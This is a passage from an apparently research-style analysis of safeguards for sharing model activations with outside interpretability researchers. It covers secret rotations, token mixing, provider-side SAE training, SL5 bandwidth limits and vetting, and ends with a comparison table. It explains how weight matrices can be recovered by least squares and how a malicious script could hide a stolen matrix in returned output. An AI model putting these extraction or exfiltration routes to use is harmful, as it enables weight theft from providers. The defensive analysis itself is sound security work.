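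*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) presents an attack on KV-Cloak, a scheme that hides a model's stored attention vectors with secret linear transformations and shuffling. The attack exploits the scheme's restricted structure. The paper notes that one known pair of original and transformed vectors would not be enough to determine a general rotation.

The provider would also have to keep the batches small, because the rotation is the same for every token in a batch. If a batch included the inputs and outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's down-projection for 14,336 tokens with linearly independent inputs, the recipient could still compute a working copy of that matrix.

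Changing the rotation for each small batch would not stop every form of distillation. The CKA loss that Dasgupta and Cohn used is unaffected by rotation, so a student could learn from each batch separately. The safeguard would therefore end SAE research, but a rival could still use the method that gave some of the largest gains in the small-student experiments.

Mixing tokens together is an even worse trade-off. In GELO, Belikov and Fedotov replace each hidden state in a batch with a secret weighted sum of all of them, which increases computation by 20 to 30 per cent. This can hide a prompt but not the weights. If the provider mixes a matrix's inputs and outputs in the same way, the mixed outputs are still the matrix times the mixed inputs, so least squares can still recover the matrix. An SAE would also learn very little from the mixed states.

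### SAE training on the provider's machines

The provider can avoid most of these problems by training the SAE itself and keeping the raw activations on its own servers. An SAE with 16,384 entries for a model with a width of 8,192 is about 540 MB at two bytes per number, while the 8 billion vectors used to train it would fill 131 TB.

Researchers would lose flexibility. They often find mistakes by looking at the data, and many of their projects involve changing the training method. Each new attempt would need the provider's staff and computers.

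Researchers would regain some flexibility if the provider ran their code for them, but the provider would have to check that code carefully. A malicious script could solve for one of the model's weight matrices on the provider's machine and hide the result in the file it returns. One down-projection matrix from Llama 3.1 70B takes up 470 MB, which is less than the SAE.

The risk also depends on what the provider returns. A finished SAE reveals the model's hidden width but contains none of the model's weight matrices. Returning a transcoder for every layer, though, would give the recipient a rough version of much of the model. The provider could keep transcoders on its servers and let researchers query them there. It should also limit how much feature data it returns, because a recipient who has an SAE's decoder can turn feature activations back into approximate hidden states.

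### Bandwidth limits in the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting models against the most capable state attackers. Its contributors included people from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft would keep a model's weights in isolated "weight enclaves", with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. It gives no figure for the limit. Each company would choose one low enough that stealing its weights would take an attacker unacceptably long.

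Suppose a company wants to limit outbound data so that stealing the weights of a model like Llama 3.1 70B would take at least a year. The weights fill 141 GB at 16 bits, so the limit would be about 4.5 kilobytes per second. At that rate, exporting the 131 TB of hidden-state vectors used to train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) would take about 930 years. Exporting the vectors for just 50 million tokens would take nearly six years, but exporting the trained SAE would take about a day and a half.

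Thiergart and colleagues assume the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and say a company needs other controls if it isn't. Bulk export of hidden states breaks this assumption. They propose doing data-heavy work, including mechanistic interpretability, inside the enclave and sending out only summaries or the information people need. They would require encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit.

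A limit this strict would also prevent an outsider from completely reconstructing the model from activations within that year, because that takes at least as much data as the weights contain, and usually more. A bandwidth limit that protects the weights therefore can't also permit bulk export.

Most providers do not yet operate at this level of security, which the draft is meant to make possible by 2028 or 2029. A company that adopted this level would have to end bulk export or make an exception for it, so researchers who rely on raw data may eventually have to work inside the enclave.

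### Vetting, contracts and logs

The remaining safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, reduce the chance that someone misuses the data. A company can ask evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements, give them accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their role requires, and record which files they open. For the most sensitive work, it can screen evaluators and have them work in a supervised room.

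They argue mainly that other industries already use these measures routinely. They also point out that AI companies often commission outside assessments voluntarily, which suggests the companies find the benefits worth some risk. They admit that the safeguards take staff time and that companies may have few people with the right experience.

The argument is convincing for evaluations, which are short and can run on the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. But interpretability projects often last months, and an access log shows who downloaded a dataset but not what they did with it.

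Contracts can forbid recipients to train imitation models, combine data from different sites or pass the data on, and can set a date for deletion. A university has reason to comply because it could otherwise lose its reputation and future access. These terms would not stop a state-backed thief who breaks into the university's servers, so the provider should also check how recipients store the data.

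Applying a different fixed rotation to each recipient's data could help the provider trace leaks, although it does not prevent copying. The provider can compare a leaked dataset with the model's real activations to work out whose copy it was. This would catch only careless thieves, because a careful one would apply another rotation before leaking the data.

The SL5 draft goes much further, with five levels of vetting that run from basic background checks to verified interviews. Only people at the highest level may enter areas with protected information without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Few visiting academics would reach that level quickly, so a company that wanted their help would have to escort them or run their experiments for them.

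### Protection and research cost compared

The table assumes that the provider uses each safeguard on its own.

| Safeguard | Weight reconstruction | Distillation | Design details | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap high enough for SAEs | Almost no protection | Almost no protection | No protection | Little |
| One middle residual site | Withholds the pairs that least squares needs | Weak protection | Width exposed | Transcoders, tracing between layers |
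| Different text for each site | Withholds matching pairs | Weak protection | Width and layer count exposed | Transcoders, following a token between layers |
| No logits or final hidden state | Protects the output matrix | Removes the more useful signal | Little protection | Some work on next-token scores |
| No residual stream before the first layer | Protects the embedding table | Almost no protection | No protection | Almost none |
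| No chosen-input access | Stops curvature attacks | No protection | No protection | Patching and steering |
| Rounding or noise | Weak against an attacker who adjusts | Weak protection | May hide the number format | Weak features, if the noise is strong |
| Fixed secret rotation | Does not stop a working copy | No protection | Width exposed | Almost none |
| New rotation for each small batch | Strong unless repeated text links the batches | CKA still works | Width exposed | SAEs, transcoders and probes |
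| SAE training by the provider | Strong if the provider checks all code | Strong | Width exposed | New training methods, direct inspection of data |
| Bandwidth limit set by model size | Strong | Strong for hidden states, weak for text | Little protection | All bulk export |
| Vetting, contracts and logs | Lower chance of misuse | Lower chance of misuse | Lower chance of disclosure | Work by people who cannot get approval |
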